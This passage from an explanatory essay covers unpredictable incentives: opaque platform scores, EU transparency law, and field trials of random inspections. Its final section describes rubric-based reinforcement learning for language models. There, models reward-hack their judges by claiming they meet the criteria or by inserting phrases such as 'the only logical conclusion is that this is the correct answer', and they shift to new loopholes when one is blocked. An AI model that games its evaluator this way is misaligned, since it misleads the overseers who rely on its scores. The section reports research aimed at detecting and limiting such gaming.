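*Invisible cages*, Rahman's doctoral dissertation on an online labour market, calls this "superstitious reactivity", because people could never check whether anything they did had helped them succeed. A freelancer who sees her score go up after she starts replying to messages faster may keep doing it for years, even if the algorithm ignores reply times. In that case her effort is wasted, unlike Anna's balancing.

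Anna could insure herself by working on both results because she knew that only those two could count. A freelancer who doesn't know which things might count can't cover them all. Spreading her effort may mean spending time on things that nobody scores, and avoiding risk may mean turning down an unusual job or a difficult client. Cutting back is then a reasonable response, but Bentham, like Bevan and Hood, hoped uncertainty would have the opposite effect.

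The platform could also change its criteria. *Inside the Invisible Cage* (Rahman 2024) describes how employers can use algorithms to change the rules without notice, explanation or a way to appeal. A freelancer whose score drops then can't tell whether her work got worse, a client marked her down or the platform changed its formula. She may have little power to punish the platform for changing the rules. The dissertation reports that users unwittingly gave it full permission to use opaque algorithms when they accepted the terms of service, and those who rely on it for most of their income can't easily leave. Concern for its reputation therefore gives the platform less reason to be fair to them than to people with other work.

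Rahman's evidence comes from interviews and observation on one platform, with no comparison group working under an open score. Rahman doesn't estimate how much the secrecy reduced the freelancers' earnings, or how much the platform gained from being able to tell them apart. Some of the anxiety would probably have existed under a public formula, since people with low scores lose work however well they understand the score.

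### What European law lets people find out

Rahman (2021), in *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers*, noted that American officials had signalled plans to force platforms to be more open. The European Union has gone further, though its rules cover only some forms of opacity.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a general right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that affect them significantly. Exceptions apply, for example, when a contract requires such a decision or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation's preamble mentions automated recruitment and predictions of someone's performance at work, so an algorithm that sets bonuses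 or ranks freelancers could well fall under these rules.

The main ruling on what counts as meaningful information is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check found she wasn't creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the score, told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court held in 2019 that this wasn't enough to let her understand the score. The company gave her nothing more, and the Vienna city authority responsible for enforcing the decision said the company had done its duty.

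A Vienna court then asked an expert what the company should disclose. He wanted CK to have the data it used about her, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was accurate. This would have revealed the secret rule to anyone who asked.

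The Court of Justice of the European Union required less. A company must describe the procedure and principles it applied in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. It doesn't have to hand over the algorithm, and a complicated formula wouldn't be an adequate explanation. The court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. That is useful to someone who has been scored unfairly, but someone who wanted to game the score would ask for the same information. This hardly matters with dates of birth, but it might matter more with a freelancer's rating, because freelancers can change the things that count.

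Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which acts like the outside auditor and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data when this would reveal a business secret, and datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains why that provision conflicts with the ruling. The GDPR allows national laws to restrict the right of access for certain purposes, such as protecting the rights of others, but a company can't keep everything secret just because disclosure might help people game its score.

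A scoring company also can't avoid the duty by leaving the final decision to its client. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the court had already ruled in a case about SCHUFA's credit scores that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it.

The Platform Work Directive, Directive 2024/2831, goes further for people who work through apps and websites. Platforms must tell workers which main parameters their automated systems use and how much each one matters, both by the first working day and before making changes that affect working conditions. Only a human may decide to suspend or close someone's account. These rules also cover self-employed people, so they would probably have given freelancers like those Rahman studied most of what they lacked.

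The directive doesn't apply to platforms directly, because each member state has to write it into its own law by 2 December 2026. Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) was tracking national progress in late April. CMS's *From gig to guarantee*, an undated law firm page, reported that Hungary had not yet taken any steps. Internet Policy Review's *A window of opportunity at risk* raises concerns about how Germany will implement the directive, which is meant to protect more than 28 million people across the EU. Parekh and Bell, two lawyers writing for employers, also stress in *EU Platform Work Directive* that it is uncertain what each state will do. A worker in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the GDPR for some time.

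Neither law seems to rule out a lottery with published odds. A platform could tell its drivers that each month's bonus will depend on either punctuality or customer ratings, chosen at random with equal odds after the month ends. The drivers would know the parameters and their importance, and would still have a reason to work on both. The platform would still have to meet any minimum wage whatever the draw, which limits how much pay it could leave to chance.

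Fixed secret weights are harder to defend. A platform covered by the directive would have to disclose how much each main parameter counts, though it could perhaps keep minor ones secret. An employer outside the directive that uses an algorithm to make decisions without human involvement must explain the algorithm's logic but can probably keep the exact formula secret. Random checks seem legally safe as long as people know they exist.

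The biggest remaining gap is ordinary human discretion. A manager who reads the sales figures and decides the bonus herself makes no automated decision, so the GDPR's rules on explaining one don't apply to her. The directive doesn't apply either if she works for an ordinary company. National employment law may require her to treat staff equally or follow a bonus agreement, but workers who suspect favouritism will usually need evidence of how she decided. Hospitals and schools can't use the GDPR to find out how a regulator scores them, because it protects only individuals.

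## Field evidence on predictable and unpredictable checks

Schools and hospitals often don't need a legal right to know how a regulator will judge them, because they can look at what it checked last time. Examiners and inspectors have habits that the people they check can study for years. The models leave this out, because each toss of Anna's coin is independent of the last and Lazear's drivers can't guess where the police are hiding.

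### Exams that repeat themselves

Each American state publishes standards for what pupils in each grade should know, and an exam can test only some of them. If examiners made a new selection each year, teachers would have a reason to cover them all. In 2014, Jennifer Jennings and Jonathan Bearak analysed three states' exams question by question and found that examiners favoured the same standards year after year. Pupils also did better on the questions that tested those standards.

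The obvious explanation is that teachers noticed the pattern and spent more time on the standards likely to be tested. Exam results can't confirm this because they don't record what happened in lessons. Examiners may favour a standard because it is central to the subject, in which case teachers would spend more time on it anyway. Some standards may also be easier to learn, or easier to test with simple questions. Even if teachers did follow the exams, the scores don't show whether they took the extra time from untested standards or from something less valuable, such as a film at the end of term.

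A second test with no stakes would help to show whether teachers had been coaching pupils for particular questions. They probably had if pupils did well on the favoured standards in the official exam but not in the second test. *The Design of Performance Pay in Education* (Neal, 2011) recommends separate tests of this kind for measuring what pupils know. For deciding teachers' pay, it recommends exams that share no questions and no format with the previous year's. A teacher who knows that fractions always appear as multiple-choice questions can train pupils to rule out obviously wrong answers. If next year's exam might ask for a written explanation or a diagram, teaching pupils to understand fractions is safer.

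Education authorities repeat some exam questions partly to compare results between years. If the average mark rises from 58 to 62, the pupils may have learned more or the exam may have been easier. Repeated questions help examiners tell which, but teachers can prepare pupils for them. Neal argues that authorities who use one test both to set teachers' pay and to track progress will fail at both.

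His solution is to pay teachers according to how their pupils rank against other teachers' pupils. Ranking doesn't require a comparison with last year's scores, because all the ranked pupils sat the same exam, and an unexpectedly hard exam is hard for all of them. He wrote that such contests were rare in education and that nobody was running one on a large scale. The proposal rests on economic reasoning and his review of other pay schemes, so it still needs a trial in which some schools get varied exams and others get repetitive ones.

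### Pollution on the days when nobody measures it

Counties have to keep particle pollution below national limits, but many air monitors run only one day in six, on dates the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes in advance. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a monitor cost about $41,000 a year to run every day and $21,000 to run every sixth day. It chose a fixed cycle because random dates would have been harder to administer. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to examine air quality on the other five days.

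Zou studied 1,193 sites where pollution was monitored every sixth day between 2001 and 2013, and found that pollution around them was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The monitoring schedule is the likely cause, because hardly anything else runs on a six-day cycle. The gap disappeared when a monitor closed, and Zou found no gap near monitors that ran every day or near those that measured pollutants without a legal limit.

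The 1.6% gap is about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends, but the average includes places that had little reason to cheat. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and was close to zero when the air had been clean. Counties that break the limits face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal money for roads. Local governments seem to have played some part, as they were 10% more likely to issue a public warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on a monitored day. But Zou estimates that this affected only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it can't explain much of the gap. It is less clear what the factories did.

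Where monitors ran every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and could easily have been due to chance, even though the schedule was just as public. More frequent checks may therefore partly substitute for unpredictable ones, perhaps because it is harder to hold down pollution on a third of all days than on a sixth. However, Zou still found a gap at sites monitored every third day that were far from any daily monitor.

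Random dates wouldn't have removed every opportunity to cheat, because local governments run many of the monitors, and someone who can switch off a monitor doesn't need to guess the date of the check. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to stop working when the local government issued an alert for forecast bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

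### Fixed and varied checks in two trials

Zou couldn't compare the six-day calendar with a random one because the EPA never used a random one. Two randomized trials, on fish markets in Chile and roads in India, compared predictable checks with unpredictable ones.

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, a popular and cheap fish, every September, when it breeds. Most buyers get their hake at outdoor markets, where groups of sellers move together between neighbourhoods in a fixed weekly pattern. For the 2015 ban, the fisheries authority let Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022, *Slippery Fish*) choose at random which of 106 groups its inspectors would visit. Inspectors visited 39 groups on a regular schedule, such as every Monday and Wednesday at nine, and 44 groups on days that changed from week to week. They did not visit the other 23. An inspector who found hake confiscated it and fined the seller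 $200, about two weeks' earnings.

The researchers also sent 29 trained shoppers to the markets to ask for hake even when none was on display. During the month, the share of stalls selling hake fell by 36 percentage points in the comparison groups. Irregular visits reduced it by a further 19 points and regular visits by a further 6, though the 6-point drop could easily be chance. The difference between the two schedules is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.036). Half of the visited groups were in towns where the authority was also running a publicity campaign about the ban, but the campaign didn't noticeably change the effect of the visits.

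The Indian trial took place in the state of Rajasthan, where the police had hardly ever tested drivers for alcohol. Surveyors visited the comparison areas on 925 nights and saw checkpoints on seven. The main round, in 2011, covered 183 police stations, and J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India* reports that 123 of them ran checkpoints. Each station's chief named the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. Some stations always checked the best road, on the best day of the week, while others moved between the three roads on random days. Both groups ran one, two or three checkpoints a week, from seven to ten in the evening, for up to three months.

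Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, estimate that rotating and fixed checkpoints together reduced night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25% over the campaign and the three months after it. Rotating checkpoints reduced accidents by 35% and deaths by 36%, while fixed checkpoints had no clear effect. The advantage of rotation is statistically convincing for accidents but not for deaths.

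The size of the effect is less certain. In the paper's abstract, the falls of 17% and 25% are for rotating checkpoints alone, but in its main text they are for all the checkpoints. *Neighborhood*, a summary of the 2019 version by the crime-policy centre CEBCP, puts the effect of rotation at 29 to 30%. All these figures favour rotating checkpoints over fixed ones.

The police varied the road and the day of the checkpoints but not the hour. Daytime accidents rose somewhat in the areas with rotating checkpoints, though the rise could be due to chance. Some people may have started travelling or drinking before seven.

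### What the sellers and drivers learned

A seller who knows when inspectors will come can obey the law on those days and break it on the others. Suppose selling hake adds $10 to her daily profit and she works four market days a week. If the inspectors always come on Tuesday, she sells hake on the other three days. If they might come on any of the four, her expected fine is $50 a day and she stops selling it. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak found that the same sellers were more likely to offer hake at markets inspectors had never visited and on weekdays when inspectors had never come. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the inspectors chose which of a group's markets to visit, partly for convenience.

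Random days don't prevent the seller from learning what the inspectors overlook. Some sellers hid their hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed that they had frozen it in August, before the ban, and the inspectors tended to let them off. Many of these sellers assured the undercover shoppers that the fish was in fact fresh. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, a seller who hides her hake can expect

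gain = extra profit − cost of hiding − fine × chance of a visit × (1 − g)

where g is her chance of fooling an inspector who comes. Each visit makes her think that more visits are likely, which discourages her, but it also raises g. If hiding the fish costs her $2 a day, and the chance of a visit is one in four, she goes back to selling hake when g passes 84%.

Hardly any stalls hid or froze hake at the start of the month. By the end, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in the inspected groups did so, and after a fourth visit practically all of them did. In markets more than ten kilometres from any inspected group, no stalls did. Hiding and freezing also made the inspections look more effective than they were. The inspections reduced the share of stalls displaying fresh hake, which was all that inspectors could see, by 18 percentage points. They reduced the share selling hake in any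 form by only 13 points, a fall that could be due to chance.

Learning might explain why one visit a week seemed to work better than two. Weekly visits cut hake sales by 16 percentage points and twice-weekly visits by 7. The gap could be due to chance, but sales in the two sets of markets started out similar and then diverged, as expected if sellers who get more visits learn to evade them sooner. In the model, the advantage of fewer visits lasts only until all sellers have learned, after which more frequent visits deter more sales. A regulator enforcing a one-month ban might therefore want fewer visits than one enforcing a permanent rule.

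The publicity campaign, which told shoppers about the ban through letters, flyers and posters, reduced hake sales by 13 points on every measure the researchers used. Sellers who faced only the campaign didn't hide any fish, presumably because hiding it doesn't help if customers don't want it. The Chilean government later expanded the campaign.

In Rajasthan, too, the fixed checks wore out. The more often a station checked the same road, the fewer drunk drivers it caught there each night, but the catch held steady at rotating checkpoints. Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model in which drivers learn from their own trips. A driver starts with a guess p about the chance of a checkpoint on a road, which he holds as firmly as if he had already driven it on n nights. After one more trip, his guess is

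(n × p + 1) / (n + 1) if he met a checkpoint

(n × p) / (n + 1) if he didn't

On the second-best road, they estimate that p was about 12% and n about 8. Meeting a checkpoint there raises a driver's guess to 22%, and a clear trip lowers it to 11%. On the third road, they estimate that n was close to zero, so one clear trip persuades him that the road is safe. This estimate is imprecise, but it explains how drivers could get around a fixed checkpoint. Drivers who knew about the campaign had good reason to try the third road, and they soon found that nobody was checking it. In the simulations, drunk driving on that road drops at first and then recovers quickly.

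Drunk drivers were slower to return to the second road. The police planned one last checkpoint there in every area a week after the campaign. Where the checkpoints had rotated, they caught 63% fewer drunk drivers than in the comparison areas. Where they had never checked that road before, they caught 32% fewer. Drivers who had seen the police on one road apparently suspected that they were on the other too, and this suspicion faded after about 39 days. Only about 60% of stations carried out the final check, though Banerjee and colleagues found no sign that this skewed the comparison.

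### Keeping people guessing

Drivers also learn how long campaigns last. Before the trial, Rajasthan's traffic campaigns had usually consisted of one or two checkpoints, and drivers behaved as if a new campaign had about a 20% chance of ending each night. Banerjee and colleagues used their model to calculate how a station should spread 20 checkpoints over up to 120 days, depending on what drivers already believed.

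| What drivers know | Best length of campaign | Share of checkpoints on the best road | Predicted fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing until they meet a checkpoint | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| That a campaign has begun | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| How long campaigns last and how the police divide the checkpoints | 20 days | 90% | 97% |

In the first case, the police need a long campaign on all three roads to convince drivers that this campaign is different. Announcing the start helps a little, because drivers then stay sober from the first night. Unlike the Belgian radar announcements, this announcement doesn't reveal which road the police will be on. In the last case, drivers know from long experience that a campaign runs for 20 days, so a single encounter is enough to keep them off the roads for a while. Putting the police on the busiest road produces many encounters most quickly.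 But two of the 20 checkpoints still have to go elsewhere, because drivers who knew that the other roads were clear would use those.

These are predictions, and the last is far from anything the police tried. It also depends on an estimate that drivers dislike meeting the police far more than they enjoy driving home drunk. If that is right, Rajasthan was above Lazear's threshold, where even a few hidden checks deter people, which would help explain why spreading them out worked. Where fines are small or drivers can escape with a small bribe, the police might do better to concentrate their checks. The researchers considered randomizing an announcement campaign too, but they couldn't be sure of reaching every driver in time.

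Unpredictable checks also take more money and effort to run. In Chile, irregular visits required inspectors to be on call for longer, and the fisheries authority found them harder to organise. Researchers drew up the varied schedules in both trials. Left to themselves, inspectors might return to convenient days and favourite places, and sellers could exploit that pattern as easily as a published schedule. Chile's inspectors could also have made hiding less reliable by varying how they searched, for example by opening the coolers on some visits. The freelancers under a secret score had the opposite problem, because they saw too little to learn any pattern.

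### Hospitals that did as well when surprised

Danish public hospitals used to know in advance when surveyors would come to check them against national standards. Critics said this let hospitals appear better than they usually were. In *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) invited every public hospital in the country to join a trial, and 23 (77%) agreed. They randomly assigned 12 to unannounced surveys and 11 to announced ones. The surveyors used a shortened version of the national standards.

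The researchers expected the hospitals surveyed without notice to do worse, according to Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, *unannounced periodic surveys on public hospitals*. But Ehlers and colleagues found no difference in how well the two groups met the standards.

Danish hospitals may not have been improving their performance just for the surveys. The standards may have covered things like written procedures and staff training, which a hospital can't fake in a few weeks and has no reason to drop afterwards. It is also possible that the hospitals facing surprise visits kept their standards up all year while the others caught up just before the survey, so surveyors saw no difference even though surprise had worked. Distinguishing these explanations would require a measure of care between surveys, comparable to the shoppers' visits in Chile or the satellite readings over the American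 counties. With only 23 hospitals, the trial could also have missed a modest difference.

The trial varied only whether hospitals knew the survey date in advance, and all of them could read the standards. A hospital that met the listed standards and neglected everything else could therefore pass either kind of survey. Bevan and Hood's main proposal, to make the targets themselves uncertain, would have put such a hospital at risk.

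Evidence from American hospitals suggests that they behave differently while inspectors are present, even when the visits are unannounced. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, arrives without notice and stays for about a week. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (2017) compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during those weeks with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after, from 2008 to 2012. Those admitted during an inspection were less likely to die within 30 days, particularly at major teaching hospitals.

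Nobody outside the Commission should know the date beforehand, so patients treated during a survey ought to be similar to those treated at other times, and the staff probably did something differently while the surveyors were there. AcademyHealth, a health-research organisation, points out that employees know when a survey is under way and that hospitals now train them in "survey readiness". The study had no hospitals with announced surveys, so it can't show whether keeping the date secret improved care in ordinary weeks.

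### From checks to pay

Most of these studies vary when or where a check falls, and few vary which task counts, so they test the lottery over pay rates only indirectly. A market that inspectors never visit is somewhat like a task that never earns a bonus, and the sellers and drivers moved towards whatever was unwatched, as Ederer and colleagues would expect of Anna. But the seller was deciding whether to break a rule, while Anna decides how to divide her effort between two things her employer wants. Lazear's model of hidden police fits the seller better, and it does not depend on people disliking risk.

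The lottery works only if people dislike risk enough, and neither trial's results are broken down by attitude to risk. The stakes were also large, and a seller who stood to lose two weeks' earnings might take an uncertain visit more seriously than a salesman would take an uncertain share of a small bonus.

The studies also leave out the main cost of the lottery, the risk premium. Police in Rajasthan don't have to persuade people to keep driving, so they don't compensate drivers for uncertainty. Unpredictable checks could therefore be well worth having even if unpredictable bonuses were not.

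The exams are the closest evidence on the question of which task counts, because a teacher can choose to neglect any one standard. Jennings and Bearak's results suggest that teachers respond when the choice of tested standards is predictable. To learn what happens when it is unpredictable, a state could draw the standards at random for some districts and keep the usual ones for others, then give every pupil the same no-stakes test on all the standards.

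To test the lottery directly in a workplace, an employer would have to assign staff at random to either announced equal rates or a coin toss between two rates, with the same average pay. The employer would need to measure both results for everyone, including the one the coin didn't pick, ask people beforehand how they felt about gambles, and find out how much extra fixed pay the coin-toss group wanted. The test should include a third group paid for the worse of its two results, since that simpler rule might work as well. It should run for many months, because sellers in Chile needed only four weeks to learn how to get around the inspectors.

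## Randomly chosen reward criteria in the training of language models

A trial like that is easier to run on language models than on a sales team, because a developer can train two copies of one model under different reward schemes and compare them. In 2026, researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, rewarded some copies for meeting a fixed list of criteria and others for meeting a part of the list chosen at random at every step. In most of their tests, the copies trained on random criteria gave better answers late in training, but probably not for the same reason that a coin toss balances Anna's work.

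To train a model this way, the developer gives it a prompt, such as a question about a child's injured elbow, and has it write several answers. A second model, the judge, checks each answer against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the judge marks as met. The training algorithm, a form of reinforcement learning, then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average and less likely to write answers like the rest. After hundreds of steps, whatever earns marks from the judge has become common, and often that is better content. But if some answers open with a bulleted summary and the judge marks them as "well-organized", such summaries also become more common, even if the rest of the answer is poor.

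AI researchers call this reward hacking, and the model doesn't have to plan it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a cruder case, in which a model increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation the prompt asked for. The judge could still score these answers highly. By step 600, all eight answers to a prompt got full marks in 41% of cases, so the rubric could no longer separate good answers from bad ones.

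### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves a random subset of the rubric's criteria out of the reward at each training step, usually about 30% or 50% of them, and always keeps at least three. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra compute. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, since otherwise one answer might beat another only because its criteria were easier.

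They trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, on medical and science questions whose rubrics average nearly 30 criteria. GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, was the judge during training. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to separate test questions with their own rubrics. The medical test has 1,000 prompts from HealthBench with physician-written criteria, and the science test has 368 questions from ResearchQA. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, so it is affordable for occasional tests but not for training.

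Without dropout, the two judges' scores for the largest model on the medical test rose together for about 240 steps. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31% and fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. If the training judge had only been too generous by a fixed amount, its score would have fallen too.

The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, after the decline had begun.

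| Model size (parameters) | Test | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 8 billion | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |

For the largest model on science, 50% dropout also cut the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected from 37% to under 30%. The gains were biggest on criteria that required real content. At step 600, the stronger judge accepted 56% of the criteria that required comparisons, compared with 42% without dropout. Scores on the training questions hardly changed, so dropout didn't simply slow learning.

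The smallest model gained nothing on medicine at 50% dropout. The largest model scored slightly lower on medicine with 60% of the criteria dropped than with none dropped (27.7 against 28.2), perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer. The biggest gain on medicine, 3 points for the middle-sized model, disappeared in a second run of the same scheme, which scored 23.1 against 23.2 without dropout. Almost every other figure comes from a single run, so gains of one or two points on medicine could easily be luck. The science gains for the largest model are more convincing because they are larger and appear at both dropout rates.

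Dropout also slowed the decline without stopping it. On science, the largest model's score fell 16 points from its peak with 50% dropout and 21.5 points without. The model's peak score without dropout was 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. A developer who can run occasional checks with a stronger judge would therefore do better to stop training at about step 200. Dropout is more useful to someone who can't tell when the decline begins.

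Rubrics often state one requirement several times. The rubric for the elbow question has 16 criteria, and four of them require, in different words, the anatomical reason why the injury mostly affects young children. If training drops eight criteria at random, it drops all four in fewer than 4% of draws. In the rest, at least one remains and still rewards the same behaviour. Yang and colleagues therefore tried block dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points across the two tests and three model sizes. But the 2.8-point gain came from the middle-sized model on medicine, where block dropout had scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout in an earlier pair of runs.

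### A lottery for an agent that ignores risk

The coin toss made Anna balance her effort because she disliked uncertain pay. Ordinary training has no built-in penalty for uncertainty. It adjusts the model to raise the average reward, and a criterion that counts half the time adds half as much to that average as one that always counts. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir to prove that whatever behaviour earns the most on average under a random reward also earns the most under the average of that reward. For the same reason, the coin toss had no effect on an Anna who didn't mind risk.

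Dropout must therefore work in some other way. Yang and colleagues consider an answer's lead, meaning how far its score is above the group's average. If training drops each criterion with probability f, then over many draws

average lead = (1 − f) × lead on the full rubric

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × sum of (lead on each criterion)²

Dropping criteria at random shrinks every answer's average lead in the same proportion, so on average training pushes the model in the same direction as before. The draws only add noise, more for some answers than for others. Suppose one answer leads by six points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of six criteria. With half the criteria dropped, both lead by three points on average. But the first leads by either six points or none, while the second leads by two to four points in more than three-quarters of draws.

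Noise slows learning, so randomly dropping criteria may slow the spread of tricks that exploit one criterion more than it slows general improvement. Yang and colleagues call this a motivating intuition, not an established mechanism. The effect looks a little like self-insurance because concentrating on one criterion makes rewards more variable, but nothing in the training makes the model prefer a steadier reward.

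The noise may not explain much. Each prompt gets its own draw, so a trick that satisfies a generic criterion such as "uses clear language" still earns reward on about half the prompts at every step. The more prompts a step covers, the more the noise from separate draws cancels out. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) shows, for a simpler training algorithm, that random errors averaging zero make learning more variable without biasing it, and that extra samples can offset the variability. Generic criteria do seem to be the dangerous ones. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training amplifies tricks that work on many prompts and suppresses those that work on few. Replacing generic criteria with specific ones might therefore help more than dropping them half the time.

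The two equations leave out a step that may matter more. The training algorithm, GRPO, divides each lead by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which depends on the criteria drawn. Suppose a rubric has two unrelated criteria with weights of 10 and 1, and half the answers meet each one. With the full rubric, the heavy criterion has ten times as much influence on training as the light one. If each criterion is dropped half the time, the light one is sometimes alone, and the division then gives it as much influence as the heavy one has when alone. Over many draws, the heavy criterion has only about 1.8 times as much influence. Dropout would then shift training towards neglected criteria, much as an employer might raise the pay for a neglected task. The effect would be much weaker with 30 criteria. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their equations stop before the division, and they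 didn't measure the effect.

Because of this division, GRPO doesn't exactly maximize the average reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that if answers either pass or fail, GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p on each prompt, where p is the chance of passing. Raising p from 90% to 99% then counts about 2.5 times as much as raising it from 50% to 59%, but this isn't the caution that the pay lottery depends on. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds that when outcomes are random, the division pushes models towards overconfident predictions.

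Developers who randomize also avoid the employer's main cost, the risk premium, because a model does not have to be compensated for an uncertain reward. They do lose some precision in the reward and, if they leave out too many criteria, some coverage of what makes an answer good.

### Changing the judge or the rubric

A developer could also vary the judge. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training models that use software tools, can draw the wording of the judge's instructions at random for each call, so that a model can't adapt to one wording. But the judge is meant mainly for evaluation, and random wording wouldn't help against a weakness that all the wordings share.

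Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found such a weakness across different judges. They trained a small model on school mathematics and rewarded it according to how likely a judge was to answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the answers came to contain many phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four judges made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. Since training responds to the average reward, drawing one of the four judges at random each time would probably have had the same result.

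Several judges can also wrongly doubt the same correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. On questions that weren't in its training, one model then refused to name 98% of such capitals that it had known. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, rejected ten or eleven of the same twelve answers, and the two models trained with it stopped naming 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known.

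Errors without a pattern did much less lasting damage than consistent ones. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted more than 80% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35 or 36% of those to new questions, which is what chance would give. Adding judges doesn't make errors random, though, if most of the judges make the same mistakes.

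Randomly dropping criteria has a similar limit. If a judge gives credit to answers that merely claim to meet the rubric, such claims can raise the score whichever criteria are kept. Random selection also can't include a criterion that nobody wrote. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that stronger judges reduced exploitation. But where the rubric left out important faults, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. *RubricArmor* (2026) criticises dropout on these grounds and repairs the rubric before training begins.

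Other researchers deliberately replace criteria as the model learns to satisfy them. *RARE* (2026) tested this by continuing to train two copies of a model from the same point, one with the old rubric and one with a revised rubric. The copy with the revised rubric was ahead by 0.12 points after five steps and 0.79 after 20. But constantly changing criteria make scores from different stages of training hard to compare, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out. Dropout avoids this problem because the full rubric stays the same and the developer can always test with it.

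Choosing which criteria to emphasise can also make results worse. Yang and colleagues tried POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate a group's answers. It scored 27.0 on medicine, below the 28.2 scored without any intervention, possibly because the model is learning to exploit those criteria. Their version left out some of the original method's smoothing and balancing, so this isn't a full test of it.

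Blocking one loophole may lead to the exploitation of another. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a model first exploited the pattern that was both common in its answers and often accepted by the judge. Ranking patterns by these two factors together identified the first one exploited in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred. Blocking that pattern delayed exploitation and shifted it to a different pattern, much as the Chilean fish sellers moved their hake into coolers.

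### Changing the average reward

If training responds mainly to the average reward, a developer can do more by changing that average than by making the reward uncertain. Under the usual weighted average of criteria, an answer can fail a critical one and make up the marks on easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) considers grouping criteria so that an answer earns a group's credit only by meeting all of them. This resembles paying Anna for the worse of her two results, which would balance her effort even if she didn't mind risk. But if a group is so large that no answer meets all its criteria, every answer scores zero on it and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

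Random checks, like Lazear's hidden police, can also work on an agent that is indifferent to risk if the penalty is large enough. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the judge the correct answer for a randomly chosen 1% of training prompts, accuracy slipped only slightly during long training, and with 10% it stayed stable. They suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness.

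The reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability of answering "Yes", which may also help explain why so few checks were enough. Suppose a fooled judge puts that probability at 99% for a wrong solution, but at 0.1% when it has the correct answer. Having the answer then lowers the reward by 6.9, or by an average of 0.069 per prompt if the judge has the answer 1% of the time. Raising the fooled judge's probability from 99% to 100% would add only 0.01. The method needs some prompts with known answers, which are easy to find in school mathematics but much harder to find for medical advice.

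## Held-out tests for trained models

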